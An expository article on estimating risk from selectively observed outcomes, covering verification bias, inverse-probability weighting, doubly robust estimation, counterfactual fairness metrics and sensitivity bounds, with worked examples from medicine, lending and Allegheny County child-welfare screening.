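# Estimating Risk for People Who Were Never Tested: Reweighting, Imputation and Counterfactual Methods for Selectively Observed Outcomes

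## The problem: outcomes seen only for people who were tested

A risk model uses facts already on file about a person to estimate the chance that they have a disease, will default on a loan or will commit another offence. Researchers build the model from past cases with known outcomes, and in many fields an outcome becomes known only because of an earlier decision. A hospital finds out whether a patient has a blocked coronary artery if a doctor orders angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant until then. Outcomes recorded only for people on one side of an earlier decision are called *selective labels*, where "label" is the machine-learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict.

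Users of the model usually want to apply it to everyone who arrives, including the kinds of people the earlier decision tended to leave out. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, found this mismatch in almost all the settings where researchers study algorithmic fairness, including lending, policing, child welfare and bail. Researchers deal with it in several ways. Reweighting counts some tested people more heavily to represent similar untested people. Imputation fills in each missing outcome with an estimate. Other methods report bounds, a range of values consistent with the data, instead of a single estimate. Each method needs some assumption about untested people that the data on tested people cannot provide, and most disagreements in this field are about whether a given assumption is believable.

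### Notation, and two naive estimates

Let X stand for a person's recorded features, such as age, symptoms and earlier results, and A for the group the person belongs to, such as sex or race. T is the testing decision, with T = 1 if the person was tested and T = 0 if not. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the person has the condition, whether or not anyone knows it. U is information that the decision-maker saw and that is relevant to Y but was never recorded, such as how ill the patient looked. An analyst has X, A and T for everybody, Y only where T = 1, and U for nobody. The same notation works in other fields, such as lending, where T = 1 means that the bank granted the loan.

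The quantity of interest is P(Y=1 | X), the risk among all people with features X. A model that learns only from tested people (a *tested-only model*) estimates P(Y=1 | X, T=1) instead. The two are connected by simple averaging:

P(Y=1 | X) = P(T=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, T=1) + P(T=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, T=0)

The analyst can compute every term on the right except the last one, the risk among people whom nobody tested.

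Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each and identical health. In each group, 200 people have a recorded symptom and a 30% risk of the disease, and the other 800 have no symptom and a 5% risk, so each group has 60 + 40 = 100 true cases. In group A, doctors test 80% of people with the symptom and 20% of people without it. In group B, they test half as many, 40% and 10%. Within each symptom level, they choose people at random.

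| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests among the 200 with the symptom | 160 | 80 |
| Tests among the 800 without it | 160 | 80 |
| Cases found | 48 + 8 = 56 | 24 + 4 = 28 |
| Cases found, as a share of people tested | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Cases found, as a share of the whole group | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

The tested-only rate is far too high because half of the tested people have the symptom, compared with a fifth of the population. The rate is the same in both groups, but this is partly luck, because doctors in both groups tested people with the symptom at four times the rate of people without it. If they had tested 40% of everyone in group B regardless of symptoms, the tested-only rate would have been 10% there and 17.5% in group A, even though the groups are equally healthy. Within each symptom level, the tested-only rates are correct, at 30% (48 of 160) for people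 with the symptom and 5% (8 of 160) for people without it. A model that takes the symptom as an input would therefore learn the right risks from these data.

An *untested-as-negative model* is trained on everyone, with each untested person counted as healthy. This is an easy mistake to make with hospital databases, where a missing diagnosis and a ruled-out diagnosis often look the same. In this example, the model estimates the risk at 5.6% in group A and 2.8% in group B. Both estimates are too low, and the twofold difference between them comes entirely from the doctors' testing habits. Even with the symptom added as an input, the model would put the risk for a person with the symptom at 24% in group A and 12% in group B, when the true risk is 30% in both. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that in such data "the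 label may record undertesting rather than disease". A clinic that used this model to decide whom to test next would direct tests away from group B.

### When the doctor knows more than the database

The tested-only model did well within symptom levels because the doctors in the example chose whom to test at random within each level, which real doctors rarely do. Suppose that 100 of the 800 people in group A without the recorded symptom look unwell, and that they include 20 of the 40 people who are ill. The other 20 cases are among the 700 who look fine. If doctors test 90 of the 100 and 70 of the 700, they still test 160 people, or 20%, as before. But the tests now find 18 + 2 = 20 cases, a rate of 12.5%, while the 640 untested people have the remaining 20, a rate of 3.1%. The true rate is 5%, so a tested-only model would overstate the risk by a factor of 2.5, and neither a larger sample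 nor a better algorithm would correct the error.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error in general:

odds of disease among the tested = odds among everyone with the same X × P(T=1 | X, Y=1) ÷ P(T=1 | X, Y=0)

In the example, doctors tested half of the ill people (20 of 40) and 18% of the healthy ones (140 of 760), so the odds of illness among the tested are about 2.7 times the true odds. When doctors test ill and healthy people with the same X equally often, this error disappears.

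This kind of error can reverse a model's ranking of patients as well as inflate their risks. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. A patient with a normal-looking tracing gets an invasive heart examination only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among examined patients, a normal tracing can therefore go together with disease, and a model that uses only the tracing may learn to treat a normal one as a danger sign. Schubert and colleagues measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a model places a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than random. Their three models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among examined patients at predicting a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients,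 the same models scored 0.38 to 0.48 against heart-related harm in the following 30 days. The drop is a rough measure because the two outcomes differ and such harm has causes other than a missed blockage. However, a simulation in which Schubert and colleagues set every probability produced the same reversal, with an AUC of 0.38 among the untested when testing was most selective.

### Two assumptions

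Most methods for estimating risk among the untested start from two assumptions, which they then accept, weaken or replace.

*No unrecorded information* means that, among people with the same X and A, testing does not depend on the outcome: P(T=1 | X, A, Y) = P(T=1 | X, A). It follows that P(Y=1 | X, A, T=1) = P(Y=1 | X, A), so outcomes in tested people can be used to estimate risk for untested people with the same X and A. Doctors' testing decisions can still depend on things missing from the database if those things are unrelated to the disease, such as a laboratory closing early on Fridays. Causal-inference researchers call a violation of this assumption unmeasured confounding. Missing-data researchers use three categories instead, and *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two vocabularies match. If testing is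 completely random, outcomes are "missing completely at random". If it depends only on recorded features, they are "missing at random", which is the assumption just defined. If testing still depends on the outcome or on something unrecorded after accounting for recorded features, they are "missing not at random".

*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every kind of person has some chance of being tested: P(T=1 | X, A) > 0 for every combination of X and A that occurs. Statisticians call this probability the propensity score. Prostate cancer screening shows how overlap can fail. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it.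 One can extrapolate from the men above the threshold, but the estimates then depend on the shape of the chosen curve rather than on data. Estimates are also unreliable when overlap barely holds, because if doctors test 1% of some kind of patient, each tested patient has to represent a hundred. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when there is no unrecorded information. An obvious reason is that experts may consistently refuse one kind of case.

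The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it also divides the population into narrower groups, some of which will contain no tested people.

An analyst can check overlap, at least roughly, by counting tests among each kind of person, but cannot check whether doctors used unrecorded information to choose whom to test. Among the 800 people without the symptom, the analyst sees 160 tests, 20 of them positive, and 640 people with no result. If the doctors had picked at random from this group, about 80 of the 640 would be ill. In this example, 20 are. The visible data would be the same in either case, and also if none or all of the 640 were ill. A model could fit the tested people perfectly and pass every check on a held-out sample of them, and the analyst still would not know how many of the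 640 are ill.

Without any assumption about the untested people, the data give only wide bounds on each group's true rate. In the original table, group A has 56 known cases and 680 untested people, so its true rate lies between 5.6% and 73.6%. For group B the range is 2.8% to 86.8%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise treats a model's error and fairness as only "partially identified", an econometric term meaning that the data confine a quantity to a range.

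Random selection is the cleanest solution because it makes the first assumption true by design. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies it to algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flags, plus a simple random sample of those it does not. If they read m of N unflagged charts, each case they find among them counts N/m times. Because the investigators control the selection, they don't have to guess why a chart was reviewed. However, the method depends on the chart showing whether the patient has the condition. If nobody looked for the disease, the patient would have to be tested, and doctors will not choose people at random for invasive tests.

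### Verification bias

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. To judge a new diagnostic test, they compare it with a definitive one, the reference standard. When the reference standard is invasive, doctors mostly order it for patients whose first test was positive. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the resulting distortion in 1978, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes gave a correction for it in 1983. It is now called *verification bias*, work-up bias or referral bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

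*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives a real example. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, only 471 had angiography. Among those 471, the scan was positive in 195 of the 200 patients with the disease, so its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, was 97.5%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, was only 14.4%. But 427 of the 1,423 patients with positive scans had angiography, compared with just 44 of the 1,265 with negative scans.

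Begg and Greenes assume that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of who gets angiography does not depend on who has the disease. The disease rate among verified patients then applies to everyone with the same result. Among verified patients, 45.7% of those with a positive scan had the disease, which implies about 650 cases among all 1,423 patients with positive scans. The rate for negative scans was 11.4%, which implies about 144 cases among all 1,265. Sensitivity becomes 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, and specificity rises to 59.2%. A third method, which allows the choice of patients to depend on the disease itself, puts sensitivity at 71.2%. The same records therefore give a sensitivity of 97.5%, 81.9% or 71.2%, and choosing between the last two depends on what one believes about how doctors picked patients for angiography. The 81.9% estimate is imprecise even if its assumption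 holds, because it rests on five patients with a negative scan and confirmed disease. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 93%.

Economists had their own version of the problem, which James Heckman treated in the 1970s as one of self-selected samples. The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors. Its main example was bail, and it used differences between lenient and strict judges to compare algorithms with judges who may act on information unavailable to any algorithm.

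### Performance scores computed on the tested

The heart-scan example involved a finished test, so there was no model to train. When a risk model is trained, missing outcomes distort both what it learns and the figures meant to reveal that distortion. As D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

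Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, isolated the second distortion with a simulation. They generated 10,000 patients with two features each and gave the model the exact formula that produced the outcomes. Its true AUC was 0.84, and its *calibration* was perfect, meaning that predicted risks matched how often the outcome occurred. For example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk had the condition. Corbin and colleagues then hid outcomes in five ways and recomputed the model's performance from the outcomes that remained.

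Hiding outcomes at random changed only the sample size. In two other scenarios, the chance of seeing an outcome depended on the features. The AUC appeared to be 0.68 when hard cases, those with a predicted risk near 50%, were more likely to stay visible, and 0.91 when easy cases were. The model still looked well calibrated in both scenarios, because the visible patients at any given X were representative of all patients with that X. This result depends partly on the model being perfect. A model that gives the same prediction to patients with different risks can look miscalibrated, or falsely well calibrated, if some of those patients are more likely to be tested than others.

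In the last two scenarios, visibility depended on the outcome, and the pattern reversed. AUC, sensitivity and specificity stayed correct because they depend only on the distribution of predicted risks within each outcome class, and the hiding was random within each class. Calibration was wrong. When positive cases were half as likely to be visible as negative ones, the odds of disease among visible patients were half the true odds, so a group with a real risk of 50% showed a rate of 33%, and the perfect model appeared to overestimate risk. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, fell from 0.75 to 0.61. A good AUC among the tested is therefore no evidence that the predicted risks are right, nor is good calibration evidence that the model ranks patients well.

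Weighting each visible patient by one over their probability of being visible recovered the true values in every scenario. Corbin and colleagues knew those probabilities because they had chosen them. With real data, researchers have to estimate them from X, and unrecorded information makes those estimates unreliable.

They also showed that a good model can look worse than it is because doctors follow its advice. Using Stanford hospital records, they trained models to predict the results of three common blood tests, so that an alert could tell doctors not to order a test whose result was predictable. If doctors follow the alerts, the easy cases drop out of the data and the model is evaluated only on the hard ones. They simulated deployment by replaying archived orders and assuming that doctors followed every alert. The AUC among the tests still performed fell short of the true AUC by up to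 20%, a gap large enough that a hospital could abandon a good tool. They corrected for this by withholding a small random share of the alerts, 5% in one set of runs, and counting each resulting test 20 times. This recovered the true AUC at every alert threshold they tried, though the estimates grew noisier as the share shrank.

### Error rates by group

Fairness research mostly compares error rates across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the model flags. A model satisfies *equal opportunity* if its false negative rate is the same in every group, and *equalised odds* if its false positive rate is also the same. Checking either criterion requires the true outcome Y for everyone, including people who were never tested.

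The simplest rule for the two groups of 1,000 flags everyone with the recorded symptom. It misses 40 of the 100 cases in each group, a false negative rate of 40%. Among tested people in group A, it misses 8 of 56 cases, or 14%. If doctors test 40% of group B regardless of symptoms, it misses 16 of the 40 cases among those tested, or 40%. An auditor who sees only tested people would report a false negative rate almost three times as high in group B, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

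It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real inequality. With the testing rates in the table, doctors find 56 of the 100 cases in group A and 28 of the 100 in group B. That difference disappears in data on tested people alone, because every known case there received a test, so the share tested is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove the general version for lending and hiring, where assessing an acceptance policy only on the people it accepted always gives an equal opportunity gap of zero, however the policy treats everyone else.

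Correcting a model for fairness on such data can leave the injustice in place. Kallus and Zhou simulated two groups of loan applicants and set a separate approval threshold for each, so that creditworthy people in both groups had equal chances of approval among past borrowers. Among all applicants the chances were unequal, and at every setting the disadvantaged group's threshold was higher than true equality required. Lenders had approved applicants according to recorded features, and the risk score was correct for everyone, so the error came entirely from equalising chances among past borrowers instead of all applicants. Kallus and Zhou also proved that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness falls on the same group that the earlier decisions disfavoured. Roughly, if lenders held one group to a stricter standard, its members who received loans are unusually strong candidates,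 and a threshold suited to them rejects creditworthy people with weaker applications.

There is a further complication, since error rates can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to testing. With p for the share of a group that has the condition and PPV for the positive predictive value, Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

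If the prevalence p differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot have equal predictive values and also equal false positive and false negative rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a calibrated score and two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the first group has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect a real difference in prevalence. But with selective labels, p is unknown. In the example, the recorded prevalences are 5.6% and 2.8% for two groups whose true prevalence is 10%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* concludes that observational data alone cannot establish whether such a difference is real or an effect of biased labels, and that finding out may require a purpose-built study or a comparison with another health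 outcome.

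## Child welfare calls: reweighting the cases whose outcomes were seen

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect. Its staff take about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and cannot investigate them all. For each call, a worker hears the allegation, looks up county records on the family and either *screens in* the call, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. The records contain hundreds of items, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the county introduced a model that condenses these items into a single risk score.

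In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) proposed that a score like this should predict the chance that someone refers the family to the hotline again within six months if the county does not investigate now. Workers have to open an investigation whenever they strongly suspect that a child is in danger, so they need to know how the family would fare without one.

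Unlike the untested patients in the hospital example, every family here has a recorded outcome, but the outcomes arose under different decisions. Write Y(out) for whether the family would return to the hotline after a screened-out call, and Y(in) for whether it would return after an investigation. The data show Y(out) only for screened-out calls. For an investigated family it is a *counterfactual outcome*, one that would have followed a decision nobody took. This is the selective labels problem again, with screening out in the place of testing. To keep the earlier notation, T = 1 still means that the analyst sees the outcome of interest, so here it means that the worker screened the call out. The testing probability, e(X) = P(T=1 | X), is the chance of that for a family with recorded features X. (Coston and colleagues code T the other way round.)

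### Families whom an investigation helped

Suppose that 100 families have identical records and that 60 of them would return to the hotline if nobody investigated. Workers investigate 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and an investigation cuts the chance of return from 60% to 10%. Then 8 of the 80 investigated families return, along with 12 of the other 20. A model trained on these outcomes will estimate the risk for such families at 20%, and its estimate would be even lower if investigations worked better. A worker who trusted that estimate might screen these families out, ending the investigations that kept their rate of return low.

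Coston and colleagues call this the observational model. It predicts what will happen if workers keep making decisions as they did in the past. In their simulations, adding the worker's decision as an input did not fix the problem. Their alternative, the counterfactual model, is trained only on screened-out calls. It is a tested-only model in the terms of the previous section, and it gives the right risk for each X if there is no unrecorded information, overlap holds, and investigating one family does not change what happens to another.

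Overlap fails for some calls. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) modeled the workers' decisions and estimated that about 20% of the county's calls had a chance above 99% of being screened in. The paper excluded those calls, although keeping them made little difference to the results. Excluding them also matters little in practice, since workers hardly need a score for a call they would investigate anyway.

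### Inverse-probability weighting

Even when a model has the right risk for every X, performance scores and averages computed on screened-out calls alone can mislead, as they did for tested patients, because those calls are an unrepresentative mix. *Inverse-probability weighting* repairs the mix by counting each observed person 1 ÷ e(X) times:

P(Y(out)=1) = average over everyone of [T × Y ÷ e(X)]

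People with T = 0 contribute zero to the average, so their missing outcomes do not affect the result. To see why the formula works, consider people with the same X, whose true risk is m(X). A share e(X) of them has T = 1. If no unrecorded information affected the selection, a share m(X) of those has the condition. The average of T × Y is therefore e(X) × m(X), and dividing by e(X) gives m(X). Averaging m(X) over the whole population then gives the overall risk.

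In the hospital example, where two equally healthy groups of 1,000 had very different testing rates, the calculation goes like this:

| | Group A, symptom | Group A, no symptom | Group B, symptom | Group B, no symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, out of total | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cases found | 48 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Weighted cases | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

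Weighting recovers 100 cases in each group, where the raw counts were 56 and 28. The estimate for group B is less certain because four people represent 40. One more case among the 80, by chance, would have raised the group's total to 110.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting also depends on getting e(X) right, which is less trivial with a thousand features than with one. An analyst who overlooked the symptom would see that doctors tested 320 of the 1,000 people in group A, give each a weight of 3.125 and arrive at 175 cases. The obvious alternative is to model the outcome instead, predict a risk for all 1,000 people and add up the predictions. That fails if the outcome model is wrong. *Doubly robust* estimation uses both models. With m̂(X) for the predicted risk and ê(X) for the estimated testing probability, it computes

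average over everyone of [m̂(X) + T ÷ ê(X) × (Y − m̂(X))]

The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second takes the model's errors on the people whose outcomes are known and weights them up to represent everyone. At a given X, the expected error of the whole expression is

(m̂(X) − m(X)) × (1 − e(X) ÷ ê(X))

The first bracket is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the testing probability is right. The product is zero in either case, so only one of the two needs to be right.

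In Group A, for example, an outcome model that wrongly ignores the symptom predicts a risk of 17.5% for everyone, or 175 cases. Among the 160 tested people with the symptom, it predicts 28 cases, but doctors found 48. That shortfall of 20 becomes 25 when multiplied by the correct weight of 1.25. Among the 160 tested people without the symptom, it also predicts 28 cases, but doctors found 8. That excess of 20 becomes 100 when multiplied by the correct weight of 5. The corrected total is 175 + 25 − 100 = 100. If the outcome model is instead right, with risks of 30% and 5%, but the weight is wrong at 3.125, the predictions still add up to 100. The errors among tested people sum to zero, so the wrong weight has no effect. If the outcome model and the weight both ignore the symptom, the total is 175 again.

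The product form also helps when both components are somewhat wrong, and they are never exactly right in real data. If each is off by 10%, the remaining error is about 1%. Mishler and colleagues prove a version of this for error rates. They show that estimates built on flexible machine-learning models can still have errors that shrink as fast as those of a simple average, even though the models' own errors shrink slowly. As a precaution, analysts usually fit the two components on one part of the data and take the average on another.

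None of these methods corrects for information that doctors use but don't record. Suppose again that group A's doctors notice which symptom-free patients look unwell, and that this time 16 of the 160 they test are positive instead of 8. The group still has 100 cases, 40 of them among the symptom-free. Weighting turns the 16 into 80, for an estimate of 60 + 80 = 140 cases. The doubly robust estimate is also 140, because an outcome model fitted to the tested patients predicts that 10% of the 800 symptom-free patients, or 80, are cases. The estimate for group B, whose doctors choose at random within symptom levels, is still 100. The two groups are equally healthy but appear to differ by 40% because group A's doctors are more perceptive.

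### Three ways to mark the same two models

Coston and colleagues compared the observational and counterfactual models in three ways. The first evaluation uses outcomes as they happened, and the second uses only screened-out calls. The third, the doubly robust evaluation, uses all calls and replaces each unknown Y(out) with the bracketed expression above. The counterfactual false negative rate, for example, is the sum of those values over families the model fails to flag, divided by the sum over all families. To check calibration, one averages the values over everyone whose score falls in a given band, say 20% to 30%, and checks that the average falls in the same band. A single family's value can be well below 0 or above 1, so only the averages are meaningful.

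The first test used simulated data, where each case's true outcome without intervention is known. Each of 100,000 cases had one numerical feature and belonged to one of two groups with the same risk. An intervention removed 90% of the risk and reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. Without any intervention, 40% of cases would have had the bad outcome, but only 17% did. The observational model performed better when judged on observed outcomes, but the counterfactual model performed better when judged on the true outcomes without intervention. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the results based on those true outcomes. The test conditions were favorable, since the fitted models had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data.

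The real data were more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. Each call had over 1,000 features, including allegation types and the workers' ratings of risk and danger. Both models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Evaluation | Which model ranks families better | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, all calls | Observational | Observational looks right, counterfactual too high |
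| Screened-out calls only | About equal | About equal |
| Doubly robust, all calls | Counterfactual | Counterfactual looks right, observational too low |

Which model scores best therefore depends on the evaluation. The bottom row is partly circular because, for an investigated call, the doubly robust formula fills in the counterfactual model's own prediction. Only the weighted errors on screened-out calls can reveal a fault in that model.

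Coston and colleagues therefore used social workers' later decisions as outside evidence. After an investigation, workers may offer the family services or, in the most serious cases, remove the child from the home. If workers judge risk well, families who reached those stages should have had higher scores at the time of the call, and under the counterfactual model they did. The observational model put more high-risk cases among screened-out families than in any other group. At the county's screen-in rate of about half, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the calls that ended in a child's removal, against 27% for the counterfactual model. Among investigated families, the observational model had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting removal and 0.40 for predicting services, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for the counterfactual model.

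An AUC of 0.62 is modest, and this kind of check cannot show that the predicted risks are at the right level. Both models also used the workers' danger ratings as inputs, so some agreement with later decisions is expected. This makes it more striking that the observational model ranked families worse than chance.

### Fairness measured on counterfactual outcomes

The same confusion affects comparisons between groups. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys receive it, and every boy who receives it passes. Under the ordinary definition, these boys are false positives because the model flagged them and they passed. An auditor would therefore find a higher false positive rate for boys than for girls, even though the model made no mistakes.

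They define each measure by the outcome without intervention. The counterfactual false negative rate is the share of people the model fails to flag among those who would have had the bad outcome without intervention. *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires this rate and the matching false positive rate to be the same in every group. Counterfactual calibration by group requires that, among people with a given score, the same share in each group would have had the bad outcome without intervention. On the Allegheny calls, judging by observed outcomes and by counterfactual outcomes led to opposite conclusions about calibration. On observed outcomes, the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race, because workers investigated Black families more often and investigation made families less likely to be referred again. On doubly robust estimates of the outcome without intervention, it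 was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the observational model underestimated the risk for both.

Equal observed error rates guarantee equal counterfactual error rates only if group differences in who gets help and in how well help works cancel out. Coston and colleagues prove this and argue that there is rarely reason to expect the differences to cancel. In the simulated data, their model's counterfactual error rates were already equal. They then applied a standard correction that equalises the observed rates. The figures below use scores instead of yes-or-no flags. The false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with the bad outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among the rest.

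| | More often helped | Less often helped |
|---|---|---|
| Observed false negative rate, before → after | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before → after | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.64 |
| Observed false positive rate, before → after | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before → after | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

The correction made the model miss more people in both groups, with the larger increase in the group that had received less help. How much harm this does depends on how well the intervention works. In further runs where the intervention removed 70% of the risk instead of 90%, the gap between the groups' counterfactual false negative rates after correction was only about one percentage point. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the hotline data, where error rates were already similar by race. Mishler and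 colleagues put the re-referral rates in those data at 24% for Black and 27% for white cases.

The harm can also fall on a group that used to receive more help. In a simulation by Mishler and colleagues, tutors had helped 60% of the minority pupils who needed tutoring and 40% of the majority pupils who needed it. A model with equal observed error rates across the two groups flags 80% of pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass. If tutoring always works, all the tutored pupils passed, so the model flags only 10% of them. Overall, it flags 38% of the minority pupils in need and 52% of the majority pupils in need. A school that tutored only flagged pupils would therefore reduce the share of minority pupils in need who get tutoring from 60% to 38%.

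Mishler and colleagues reduce differences in counterfactual error rates between groups by randomly changing some of an existing model's flags. The probability of a change depends on the person's group and is chosen to lose as little accuracy as possible. They tested the method on reoffending scores from Broward County, Florida, using release within three days of arrest as a rough proxy for the court's decision. Changing 9% of the flags brought the estimated gaps within five percentage points and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. The changes included randomly relabelling 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk, which most courts would be reluctant to explain to those defendants.

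*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general case against imposing such a rule. It considers a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants a diverse intake. It proves that, for almost every possible population and any admissions policy satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, there is another feasible policy that everyone involved would prefer, however much weight each person gives to diversity. In the paper's simulated example, dropping the rule allowed both more graduates and more diversity. The proof assumes that people agree on how to rank applicants within a group, and it applies equally to ordinary equalised odds. The result is therefore an argument against forcing error rates to match, but it does not weaken the case for measuring them on counterfactual outcomes.

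### What the screeners heard

Every estimate so far assumes that the records contain all the information the workers acted on. Coston and colleagues call this assumption untestable but reasonable for their data, which include allegation types and danger ratings. Such categories leave out much of what a caller says, though, and many tools have even less information. In the field experiment behind *Better Together?* (2025), the text of the allegations never reached the state's servers, so the developers of the risk score could not use it, but workers heard the full account read aloud before they looked at the score. Some workers may not know that the score ignores what was said on the call. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites research in which call workers differed widely in their awareness of this.

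The likely direction of the error is worrying. If workers screen out the calls that sound reassuring, then screened-out families are safer than investigated families with the same records. The counterfactual model learns from the safer ones and underestimates the risk of the rest. (In the hospital example it was the sicker people whose outcomes became known, so the estimate came out too high.)

Sometimes the training data contain the missing information, but developers cannot use it in the live score. The county's software could not process speech during a call, for instance, and race is too sensitive to use as an input. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) first fit the outcome model and the selection probability with all the available data, including allegations and race, and compute the doubly robust value for each family. They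 then train a second model to predict those values from the permitted inputs alone. On the Allegheny data, where the task was to predict which families would be offered services if investigated, the mean squared error was 0.290 for a model trained without the restricted information and 0.248 for theirs. A simpler version without the weighted correction reached 0.249, so nearly all of the gain came from using the allegations and race in training.

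### Fitting a score to the worst case

That leaves information that nobody wrote down. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, have in mind housing services, where a caseworker may learn of domestic violence in conversation but log only the answers to a survey. The true weights then depend on U, the unrecorded information, and no analysis of the data can recover them. Edmonds and colleagues instead limit how wrong the estimated weights can be, using the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006:

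1 ÷ Γ ≤ odds of T = 1 given X ÷ odds of T = 1 given X and U ≤ Γ

Gamma (Γ) is a number the analyst chooses. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that no relevant information is missing, while setting Γ = 2 assumes that unrecorded information can at most double or halve a person's odds of being observed. If the standard weight is w, the true weight lies between 1 + (w − 1) ÷ Γ and 1 + Γ × (w − 1).

Among group A's symptom-free patients, 16 tested positive. The standard weight of 5 gives an estimate of 80 cases, but the true number is 40. At Γ = 2, each positive patient can represent 3 to 9 people, so the range is 48 to 144 cases, which still excludes the true number. Doctors tested 16 of the 40 ill patients, so the odds of being tested were 16 to 24 for ill patients, compared with 160 to 640 for symptom-free patients overall. The ratio of these odds is 2.67, so Γ must be at least 2.67 for the range to include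 the true number. At Γ = 3, the range includes it but is wide, running from 37 to 208 cases.

Edmonds and colleagues go beyond a range to produce a usable score. For each candidate score, they find the permitted weights under which it fits the observed outcomes worst, then choose the score whose worst fit is best. They further restrict the weights so that the method does not guard against impossible populations. The weights must add up to the size of the whole population, and the reweighted people must resemble that population in their recorded features. They can also assume *historical rationality*, which means that caseworkers on average used what they heard to help people in greater need. This assumption rules out weights that imply a lower overall risk than the standard weights do.

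Testing the method required data in which every true outcome was known, so the researchers used 15 public datasets on subjects such as wine quality, spam and credit card default. They simulated decisions to give help that depended partly on each case's true outcome, then hid the outcomes of the cases that received help. The data are therefore semi-synthetic, with real features and outcomes but artificial selection. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and actual frequency, for four strengths of hidden influence. The strength is the factor by which the odds of going without help differed between cases with the same features and opposite outcomes. For the two methods that use Γ, the table gives the best result from the four values tried.

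| Method | No hidden influence | Factor of 7 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.201 | 0.253 |
| Doubly robust | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.235 |
| Odds-ratio limits alone | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Edmonds and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.167 |
| All outcomes known | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

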